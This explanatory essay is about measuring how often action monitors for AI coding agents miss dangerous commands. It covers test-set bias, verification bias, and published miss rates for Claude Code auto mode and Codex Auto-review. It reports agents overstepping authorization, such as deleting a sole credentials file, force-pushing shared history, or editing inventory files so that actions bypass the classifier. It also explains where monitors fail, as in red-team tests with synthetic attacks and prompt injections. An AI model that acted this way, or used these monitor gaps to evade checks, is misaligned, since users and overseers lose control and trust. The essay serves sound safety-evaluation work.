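# Estimating how often an action monitor misses dangerous commands once deployed

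## What a monitor's miss rate is, and why deployment hides it

An action monitor is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and either allows or blocks it. The monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Developers usually measure this on a test set of actions that people have labelled safe or dangerous. The result can be far from the miss rate in daily use, because test sets often contain a different mix of actions from real work. Once a monitor is deployed, hardly anyone checks the actions it has allowed.

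### Agents, actions and monitors

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. The most relevant agents here are coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as running with shell, file and network privileges, which means they can issue commands to the operating system, change or delete files, and send data elsewhere. *StateMirror* (2026) describes the loop they work in. The agent generates an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a network request. The environment executes it, and the surrounding software returns an observation, such as an error message, which the agent uses to decide what to do next.

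A monitor checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. Until recently users did this job by clicking "approve" at each prompt, and there is good evidence that they do it badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 caught a clearly dangerous command that researchers had swapped in for a routine prompt. Claude Code's auto mode and the Auto-review feature of OpenAI's Codex now pass the decision to a second model. A monitor can also be a plain set of rules. Many monitors score each action by how dangerous it looks and block everything above a chosen threshold.

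Some dangerous commands look like routine housekeeping. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers often run to delete old build files and recompile a project. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces, `clean` removes a folder of build products that the next command regenerates, but in the other it removes the source code and the project's entire recorded history. A monitor that reads only the text of the command has identical input in both cases, so it will make the same decision in both and be wrong in one.

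Whether a command is dangerous depends on more than its text. From here on, a dangerous action means one that the monitor should have blocked under a stated policy, given what the user had authorised. The policy is the written list of what to block. The default policy described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has more than twenty rules, against things like mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs.

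### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical company's coding agents propose 1,000,000 actions in a month, and one monitor checks them all. Of these actions, 1,000 are dangerous. In 700 of them the agent is about to delete something without permission, and in the other 300 it is about to weaken a security setting. The monitor misses 70 of the 700 deletions (10%) and 120 of the 300 weakenings (40%). It also blocks 0.4% of the safe actions by mistake.

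| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,806 | 995,194 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor missed. In the top row, that is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Recall is the share it caught, 81%, so the miss rate equals 1 minus recall. The false-alarm rate comes from the second row and is the share of safe actions that the monitor blocked, 3,996 out of 999,000.

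Precision, which is calculated down a column instead, is the share of blocked actions that really were dangerous, here 810 out of 4,806, or 16.9%. About five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the monitor's false-alarm rate is only 0.4%. This is because the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is only 1 in 1,000 at this company. Safe actions are so common that the 0.4% blocked by mistake come to 3,996, far more than the 810 dangerous actions the monitor caught. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous actions, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.5%.

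Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is misleading at such a low base rate. This monitor is right 99.58% of the time, but one that allowed every command would be right 99.9% of the time.

### The same monitor on a test set

Before deployment, the company tested its monitor on 730 dangerous actions. Of these, 700 were destructive deletions and 30 weakened security settings, perhaps because deletions were easier to collect. The monitor performed exactly as well on each type of danger as it later would in deployment.

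| Danger type | Miss rate | Test set | Misses in test | Deployed, one month | Misses deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive deletion | 10% | 700 | 70 | 700 | 70 |
| Weakened security setting | 40% | 30 | 12 | 300 | 120 |
| All dangerous actions | | 730 | 82 (11.2%) | 1,000 | 190 (19%) |

The company reports a miss rate of 11.2%. Nobody miscounted, and the monitor did not get worse after launch. An overall miss rate is an average of the miss rates for each danger type, weighted by how common each type is:

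deployed: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 19%

test set: 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 40% = 11.2%

The gap comes entirely from the weights. Statisticians call it label shift when classes change in frequency but the actions within each class look the same as before. Anyone who planned around the reported figure would expect 112 misses a month instead of the actual 190.

If the company knew that weakenings make up 30% of its dangerous actions, it could put the right weights into the formula. But it only sees the dangerous actions that the monitor caught. Those 810 consist of 630 deletions and 180 weakenings, so weakenings appear to make up 22% of dangerous actions. Their share looks too small because the monitor misses a larger fraction of them than of deletions.

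### Why the misses stay out of sight

A block gets attention because it interrupts the agent and, if the monitor was wrong, someone wants it corrected. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that Codex keeps a list of recent denials, from which the user can pick one and approve it for a single retry. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode also has a section on reviewing denials. An allowed action runs and the agent continues, with no comparable review.

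The evidence usually survives. Codex, for example, keeps its review transcripts by default. But nobody has checked whether the allowed actions were dangerous. The invented company has 995,194 of them, and about 1 in 5,240 is dangerous. A reviewer who picked 1,000 at random and judged each one correctly would have an 83% chance of finding no misses.

Carefully reviewing the blocked actions would give the company the monitor's exact precision, 810 out of 4,806, but not its miss rate. The blocked actions would be the same whether the monitor had missed no dangerous commands, a miss rate of 0%, or another 810, a miss rate of 50%.

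Medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias. Doctors screen men for prostate cancer with a blood test for a protein called PSA, and the definitive check is a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that doctors recommend a biopsy only when a man's PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. Researchers who leave out the unverified patients overestimate the test's recall, according to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. The company would overestimate its monitor's recall in the same way. Suppose ten of the 190 misses come to light because something broke and a user complained. If the company counts only the dangerous actions it knows about, it gets 10 misses out of 820, a miss rate of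 1.2%.

Waiting for complaints is a weak check, though medicine uses something similar. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans went on to the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. That may be reasonable for an illness that tends to cause noticeable symptoms. People will probably notice that an agent deleted a folder when they next need it, but a disabled audit log can go months without inconveniencing anyone, so complaints will probably also undercount actions that weaken security.

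### Choices that move the number before any statistics

The 19% depends on counting each dangerous action once and treating all harms equally. It also depends on every action having passed through the monitor and on somebody knowing what each user had authorised. Published figures differ on all of these points.

Real monitors do not see every action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" computing jobs, with auto mode switched on. They then judged each of the 253 actions with which the agent tried to change something:

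| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 |

That is a miss rate of 81.0%. But 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting its classifier because people can review them afterwards through version control. In these tests, the project folder also held files that listed the live jobs and stored objects. When the agent could not find the proper command for removing one, it often edited the file instead, which had the same effect. Fifty-one of the dangerous actions were file edits. Without file edits, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it saw, or 70.3%. Its false-alarm rate rises from 19.8% to 31.9%, because the count also loses 42 safe edits.

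Both miss rates are correct, but users need the 81.0% to judge how well the product protects them, while engineers need the 70.3% to improve the classifier. Confusing the two can matter a great deal when the monitor examines only a small share of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. Auto-review examined the remaining 720 and denied 7. A miss rate for Auto-review would cover only those 720 actions and would not show whether any of the other 9,280 did damage.

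The miss rate also depends on the unit being scored. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that do security testing, uses a separate label for each tool call, and a violation at one step does not make later steps count as violations. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives one label to the whole trajectory, the complete record of a run, and Qu and colleagues also count a run as overeager if the agent overstepped at least once. There are two natural ways to score a monitor on a whole session. In one of their tests, Trębacz and colleagues count a catch if the reviewer would reject any action in the trajectory. A stricter method would count a miss if any dangerous action got through.

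The miss rate per session depends heavily on the rule for counting a miss. Suppose that a session contains three dangerous actions and that the monitor has the invented company's 19% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The miss rate per session is 0.7% if a miss means allowing all three actions, and 46.9% if it means allowing at least one. Real misses probably cluster, since a monitor that has misinterpreted the user's wishes once is likely to do so again, and clustering moves both figures closer to 19%.

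Retries can make a per-action miss rate misleading. If an agent attempts the same deletion five times and the monitor blocks all but the last attempt, the miss rate is 20%, even though the files were deleted. Counting actions also requires a rule for where one action ends and the next begins. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands joined by `&&` as one action, so `make clean && make` counts once.

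Some misses do more harm than others, and a developer may want the miss rate to reflect that. If the invented company decides that a weakened security setting is three times as bad as a destructive deletion, its miss rate rises from 19% to 26.9%. If it gives deletions three times the weight instead, the rate falls to 13.8%. More often the weighting is informal. Trębacz and colleagues report 99.3% recall on three kinds of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. Recall is 90.2% across all their categories, which include destructive deletion and data tampering. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because the actions were not serious enough. Allowing these actions may well have been right, but they are still misses if the policy requires blocking them. If it doesn't, they were not dangerous actions and do not belong in the count.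 It is best to settle this in the policy before anyone sees the results.

When Anthropic graded real sessions, it rated severity on a scale from 0 to 10, with 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database. It used a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and most of the difficulty is in judging this. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around permission in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They placed each of fifty operations in four contexts, two in which the evidence permits it and two in which it does not. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once someone has revoked the delegation, even though the operation is identical. A monitor that always blocks or always allows therefore gets half the cases wrong.

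User requests are seldom as clear about what is authorised as an explicit delegation. Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a folder of five files, one of which, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. In the runs they illustrate, three of four agents deleted it. By their definition, the deletion was dangerous because the request did not authorise it. The same deletion would have been authorised if the user had said "delete everything in here".

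Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had recognised the risky operation but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Someone labelling the same action could easily read the request the same way and mark it as safe. Suppose that a lenient labeller at the invented company does this for 50 of the 190 misses but still labels all 810 correctly blocked actions as dangerous. The measured miss rate falls from 19% to 14.7% (140 out of 950), even though the monitor hasn't changed. Lenient labelling is likely to affect misses more than correct blocks, because the actions that a monitor lets through are disproportionately the ones where something in the session looks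 like permission.

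## What published miss rates for coding-agent monitors measure

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 5.7% to 81.0%, mainly because each team tested the monitor on a different set of dangerous actions. Changes to the product explain little of the gap, since the lowest figure dates from March 2026 and the highest from April.

| Miss rate | Monitor | Dangerous actions in the test | Source |
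|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions | Anthropic |
| 5.7% | Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Anthropic |
| 81.0% | Auto mode, April 2026 | 142 actions that overstepped ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues |
| 70.3% | Auto mode, April 2026 | The 91 of those 142 that the classifier examined | Ji and colleagues |
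| 9.7% | Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager cases, number not given | Trębacz and colleagues |
| 11.0% | Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | Anthropic |
| 7% | Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | Anthropic |

Anthropic and OpenAI published the 11.0% and the 9.7% as shares caught, 89% and 90.3%.

### The 52 actions behind the 17%

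Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and of its three March results it is the closest to what a user would want to know. The 52 actions come from employees' Claude Code sessions. In each case Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and the employee either denied the action or it was flagged afterwards. The set is small because it includes an action only if Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone captures and labels it.

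A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is 9 misses. If the 52 were a random draw from a large pool of similar actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in that pool would run from about 9% to 30%. For the invented company, with its 1,000 dangerous actions a month, that range corresponds to about 90 to 300 misses a month.

Even the count of 9 misses is an inference. Auto mode's classifier has two stages: a fast filter checks every action that reaches it, and a slower stage reasons about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic gives the filter's own miss rate on the 52 actions as 6.6%, which doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. No set of fewer than 61 actions can give 6.6% from a simple count. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged over several runs, since a language model can decide differently on the same input,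 or used a different set for that stage. If the 17% is also an average over runs, the interval is still about as wide, because repeating the test on the same 52 actions gives little information about other actions.

Taken at face value, the two figures show that most of the misses come from the reasoning stage. The filter lets through 6.6% of the dangerous actions, and the reasoning stage lets through another 10.4%, or about one in nine of those it receives. But the reasoning stage also cuts the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. A user who could accept about twenty times as many false alarms could run the filter alone and have a lower miss rate. Any miss rate depends on how readily the monitor is set to flag actions, so it means little without the false-alarm rate at the same settings.

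Anthropic also used these actions to design the monitor. It tuned the filter on them, and it compared results on its overeagerness test set to help decide how much of the transcript the classifier should read. A monitor usually does better on examples its developers have used than on new ones, so this reuse is more likely to have lowered the 17% than raised it.

### What people's denials leave out

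An employee can only deny an action after noticing something wrong with it. If the dangerous actions people notice are also the ones a monitor catches easily, a test set built from denials will understate the monitor's miss rate.

The study with 1,053 paid testers offers a way to check this. The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, and auto mode, judging the same commands, blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how the decisions overlapped. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. That is enough to fill in the whole table:

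| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 of 1,053 commands, or 11.0%. It missed 12.1% of the commands that people approved, but only 6 of the 143 that people blocked, or 4.2%. A test set containing only the blocked commands would therefore have understated the miss rate by more than half.

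It is hard to know how much of this applies to the 52 overeager actions. Some of them were flagged later, and Anthropic does not say how many. Those actions may have fooled a person at the time, which could make them harder than average for a monitor to catch too. But later flags depend on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it had left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth.

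Tiredness could also skew a collection of denials. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so denials probably over-represent the early part of sessions. This may not matter much for auto mode, because its block rate in the study did not change with session length.

The 11.0% also has limits. The testers designed their commands to be clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and we would learn much less about the monitor from twenty commands shown about fifty times each than from 1,053 different ones.

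### False alarms are easier to measure

Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by its employees, almost 200 times as many as the 52 dangerous actions used to measure its miss rate. The false-alarm sample can be this large because nearly all real actions are safe. A developer can run the monitor over ordinary traffic, count every block as a mistake, and get a roughly correct rate. At the invented company, this shortcut would give 4,806 blocks out of 1,000,000 actions, or 0.48%, compared with a true false-alarm rate of 0.40%. The shortcut doesn't work for misses, because the company would have to label about 52,000 randomly sampled actions to find 52 dangerous ones.

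The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper describes both of Anthropic's figures, the 0.4% and the 17%, as results "on production traffic". That is accurate only for the 0.4%. The 17% is based on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, but Anthropic selected them because somebody had objected or something had raised a flag. A reader who took the 17% for a production-traffic figure would think Anthropic had already measured the deployed miss rate.

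False-alarm rates also depend on which actions are counted. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a set of 4,000 actions from real Claude Code sessions, made for comparing monitors' false alarms. Under auto mode's rules, only 2,110 of them would reach the classifier. The rest are file reads and edits within the project, which auto mode allows automatically. With that mix, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% over all actions would be about 0.76% over the actions the classifier examines. Anthropic's post doesn't make clear whether its 0.4% covers all actions or only those the classifier examines.

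*SWE-BENIGN* excludes actions whose transcripts were too long for some of the monitors, about 2% of the total. In the source data, 2.2% of these long cases were blocked, compared with 1.2% of the others, so excluding them lowers the block rate by about a twentieth. The remaining 4,000 actions come from only 61 users. According to the dataset's documentation, a block rate measured on it should not be quoted as a monitor's false-alarm rate in deployment.

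Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI instead ran Auto-review on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Because people approve nearly everything, some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials rather than false alarms.

### Synthetic dangers

Generating test cases can provide a large enough sample to estimate a miss rate precisely. In March Anthropic tested auto mode on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the user's environment. The attempts, many of them disguised, included web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted repositories, and passwords hidden in web addresses. The monitor missed 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%.

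However, the narrow interval applies only to leaks produced by Anthropic's generator, not to data leaks in real use or to other kinds of danger. Pooling the 1,000 synthetic leaks with the 52 overeager actions would give a combined miss rate of 66 out of 1,052, or 6.3%. The overeager actions would barely affect that rate, although nothing suggests that real agents leak data twenty times as often as they overstep. Anthropic reported the two rates separately, so readers can re-weight them to match their own mix of dangers.

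In a more hostile test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions over a two-week pilot. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

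Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had worked directly on the shared attacks. If the unseen attacks also started at a miss rate of 12%, the changes Anthropic describes would have lowered it to about 7.8%. That would still be an improvement, and testing on unseen attacks gives better evidence than retesting on familiar ones alone. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

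Real traffic may not be easier for the monitor than attacks designed to beat it. Before the improvements, auto mode missed 12% of such attacks, and it had missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions. The two sets are too different, and the second is too small, for a firm comparison. But a difference would be plausible, because the classifier's most common error was misjudging permission. An overeager agent usually has some permission from the user, while an agent that uploads credentials to a stranger's server has no apparent permission.

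Trębacz and colleagues say they relied on synthetic cases to test Auto-review because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few potentially dangerous situations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of their synthetic overeager cases, which cover unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. They don't report the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. They also report that Auto-review caught 96.1% of sessions on the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, where rejecting one action in a session counts as catching it.

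None of this shows whether Auto-review misses less than auto mode does, because the 9.7% and the 17% come from different sets of cases, one synthetic and the other real. OpenAI's monitoring in production won't settle the question either, because a dangerous action that Auto-review approved would look the same as a safe one in all the statistics the team tracks. These are how often agents ask to leave the sandbox, how often Auto-review approves or rejects, the delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it often has to review.

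### Ambiguous requests

The highest miss rates come from AmPermBench, the set of 128 ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues gave to Claude Code. They placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one task, the agent may cancel the job `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. Auto mode's classifier was poorly suited to this because, at the time, its input included the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output. If the agent looked up who owned each job, the classifier did not receive the result.

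The 81.0% includes the 51 dangerous file edits that never reached the classifier. With or without them, the results differ a good deal between the four tasks:

| Task | Dangerous actions | Missed | Missed file edits | Miss rate, all actions | Miss rate, actions the classifier saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old stored files | 84 | 78 | 49 | 92.9% | 82.9% (29 of 35) |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 2 | 53.1% | 50.0% (15 of 30) |
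| Deleting code branches | 22 | 17 | 0 | 77.3% | 77.3% (17 of 22) |
| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% (3 of 4) |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 51 | 81.0% | 70.3% (64 of 91) |

The file edits raise the overall miss rate by about 11 percentage points, but most of the gap between that rate and Anthropic's 17% remains when only the actions that the classifier saw are counted. The deliberately ambiguous requests are the most likely cause of the remaining gap. Ji and colleagues say that their result is not directly comparable to Anthropic's and should not be extrapolated to production traffic.

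The 81.0% miss rate also depends heavily on one task, deleting old stored files, which accounted for 84 of the 142 dangerous actions. In that task, 49 of the misses were edits to a project file that listed the stored objects. Few real projects keep a live inventory in a file the agent can edit, though some do. If all four tasks counted equally, the miss rate would be 74.6%.

Auto mode's miss rate for dangerous actions was highest, at 94.4%, when the request named a single target. It was 77.6% when the request could match many. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats bulk operations as suspicious and does not check whether the user authorised each target. They add that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. The monitor changed the final results little. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without it and 42 with it.

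Another language model, Claude Opus, labeled the actions in this study, given a list of permitted targets for each request. A person checked 50 of the actions and agreed with 44 of the labels. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. That small change understates the uncertainty, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. All six disputes concerned file edits, so the 70.3% figure is more trustworthy than the 81.0% figure.

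The way a tester gets an agent to propose something dangerous can also determine the measured miss rate. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, put each test action in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before the user's first message. When *Ajar* put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action. This is reasonable, because auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user permits, but a tester who overlooked that could have reported a miss rate of 100%. The agent also declined to propose some of the test actions, so auto mode was tested on fewer actions than the other defences were.

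### Attack success and harmful outcomes

Many tests measure how often a run ends in harm, rather than how often the monitor misses a dangerous action. A monitor can only miss actions the agent attempts, so a poor monitor can look excellent on these tests if the agent rarely attempts anything dangerous.

For example, Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. According to Anthropic, none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The test provides almost no evidence about auto mode's miss rate, because the models resisted nearly every attack without help and left the monitor almost nothing to catch.

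More attacks got past OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving more for its monitor to catch. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which works out to 137 and 42 successes out of 720. Dividing 42 by 137 would mean that Auto-review missed about 31% of the attacks that got past the model. This estimate is uncertain because full access also removes the sandbox, which may have stopped some attacks by itself. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

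Wu and colleagues also report harmful outcomes. They tested six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which a careless response to an ordinary request does damage. Depending on the system, 14.8% to 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm. On another benchmark, they hid the harm inside a tool that the agent had to run, and the range was 35.3% to 94.1%. These percentages are shares of all tasks, including those in which the agent never tried anything dangerous. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as its classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so their results describe auto mode's design more than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

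Anthropic has published one comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use outside the company. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode does no worse than people, although users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The comparison can't be converted into a miss rate because it excludes the dangerous actions that auto mode blocked and those in unflagged sessions.

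### What to ask of a published miss rate

Suppose the invented company publishes its test result only as a single figure, 11.2%. Outsiders could learn much more from the underlying counts, 70 misses out of 700 destructive deletions and 12 out of 30 weakened security settings. A customer whose agents often change security settings would see that 11.2% is too optimistic. The counts also show how uncertain the 40% miss rate for those settings is, since its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 58%. Even if the company knew everything else exactly, including the mix of dangers in deployment, its overall miss rate could still be anywhere from 14% to 24%.

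Besides the counts for each danger type, a reader should try to find out:

- how the dangerous actions got into the test set, and whether a person or another monitor had to notice them first
- who decided that they were dangerous, and what the user had said that might count as permission
- whether the developers adjusted the monitor using the same actions
- whether the count includes dangerous actions that never reached the monitor
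- what the false-alarm rate was at the same settings, since a monitor that blocks everything has a miss rate of 0%
- which version of the monitor the figure describes, and who was using it.

The 5.7% from March, when auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably no longer describes the product. By August Anthropic had given the classifier information about the state of the user's repository and added a rule against ever approving data leaks. At first people also had to choose auto mode, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in it on every plan. People who never chose the feature may give their agents different work from those who did, and the 52 actions came from Anthropic's own staff in any case.

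Some of the relevant evidence may not be public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of Claude, with classifiers that block actions and monitors that read transcripts afterwards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

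## Undoing risk-based resampling in scores and test results

The invented company reported a miss rate of 11.2% because its test set had 700 deletions and only 30 weakened security settings. Suppose its engineers now find that they built the test set from a labelled collection of 1,000 dangerous actions with the same mix as later traffic, 700 deletions and 300 weakenings. They considered deletions the greater risk, so they kept all of them and a random one in ten of the weakenings. The keep rate, the probability that an action of a given kind stays in the data, was 1 for deletions and 0.1 for weakenings. The company can use keep rates to undo the resampling in its test result and in the scores of a monitor trained on resampled data.

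### Why builders change the mix

The company's traffic contains 999 safe actions for every dangerous one, and most of the safe ones add very little to a model's training. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) made the same point about wars. Each of their 303,814 observations was a pair of countries in a given year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. A researcher who keeps every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data and lose little precision. They advise that collecting more than two to five common cases for each rare one is seldom worthwhile.

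Builders of guard models have used similar proportions. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes models from Ant Group that check users' requests and agents' responses, with a separate classifier for each kind of risk. The training data for each classifier contain at most three counterexamples per example of the risk. The data for dangerous operations and tool abuse contain 78,611 examples and 224,060 counterexamples. Of the counterexamples, 34,256 are harmless texts written to resemble risky ones, 89,016 show other risks, and 100,788 are ordinary harmless texts.

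Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, used 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe examples to train a model that checks an agent's next step. Real unsafe runs were too rare, so they generated a pool of 7,907 safe and 2,908 unsafe records and sampled from it. Because the pool has fewer than 3,500 unsafe records, some must have supplied more than one example, perhaps once as a single step and once as a whole run. Undoing the balancing would only restore the pool's 27% unsafe share, which does not measure how often real agents misbehave. The share is close to one in four because the generator makes one unsafe run and three safe ones at a time.

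The training mix can change how often a monitor misses unsafe cases. With standard reinforcement learning, StepGuard missed 11.7% of unsafe cases in tests and flagged 24.7% of safe ones. A version trained on 70% safe examples missed 23.8% and flagged 15.5%. StepGuard gives a verdict rather than an adjustable score, so its builders have to make this trade-off during training.

*Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an older classifier, built at Huawei to check commands typed by the people who maintain cloud servers. It sorts commands into SAFE, RISKY and BLOCKED, the last for commands that must never run. The team cut its labelled data to match the mix in production, about 80% SAFE, 20% RISKY and 0.3% BLOCKED, so precision measured on that data needs no correction for the mix.

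This left the test set with almost no BLOCKED commands. It held a tenth of the dataset's 47,158 commands. If 0.3% of those were BLOCKED, there should have been about 14, but nearly all the recalls reported for that class are multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were about eight. If so, the classifier caught seven of eight, a miss rate of 12.5% with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 47%. Its 25-percentage-point lead in recall over the best earlier system would then be a difference of two commands.

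Notaro and colleagues also miscalculated when they scaled their results up to production. They assumed 3 million commands a month, 20% of them dangerous, and reported that a gain of 1.4 percentage points in recall would catch about 60,000 more dangerous commands. The correct figure is 8,400.

Some researchers doubt that resampling is worthwhile. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) argued that it has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as they are and choosing the threshold afterwards. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risks, found that resampling hardly improved how well they ranked patients and often made the predicted probabilities much worse. Neither work tested language models, and StepGuard's results suggest that the training mix matters more when a model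 returns only a verdict.

### How the engineers chose what to keep

The right correction depends on what the engineers looked at when they decided which actions to keep.

Whoever resampled the data may have chosen which commands to keep using only features the monitor also sees. For example, they might keep every command containing `rm`, which deletes files, and 1 in 100 of all other commands. If 1 in 50 `rm` commands was dangerous before, 1 in 50 still is, because nobody considered whether a command was dangerous before keeping it. In principle the probability that a given action is dangerous stays the same, so the monitor's scores need no correction, and applying one would make them wrong. In practice a model with limited capacity fits best where it has the most data, so its scores may shift somewhat. The overall miss rate on a test set resampled this way is still wrong, because `rm` commands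 make up too large a share of the dangerous actions.

If the engineers selected by label, keeping every dangerous action and a random 1 in 1,000 safe ones, the odds of danger rise 1,000-fold for every kind of command, so a single correction fixes all the scores. Dropping safe actions at random doesn't bias a test's miss rate, which counts only dangerous actions, or its false-alarm rate. But it raises precision, from 16.9% to 99.5% for the invented company's monitor.

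Whether engineers keep an action often depends on both its label and its features. For example, graders might rate the severity of each dangerous action, and the engineers might keep the severe ones. Severity depends on what the command does, so some kinds of dangerous action are kept far more often than others. Because of this, and because safe actions are selected by a different rule, no single correction works for all actions.

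This can happen by accident. King and Zeng describe a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients have cancer, but they also seek medical care and found the right specialist, and researchers could mistake those traits for signs of cancer. Similarly, if a monitor's dangerous examples came from sessions that users reported and its safe ones from random traffic, it might learn to recognize reported sessions instead of dangerous commands. One remedy is to take the safe examples from reported sessions that turned out to be harmless, but the monitor's scores would then be valid only for the kinds of sessions that users report.

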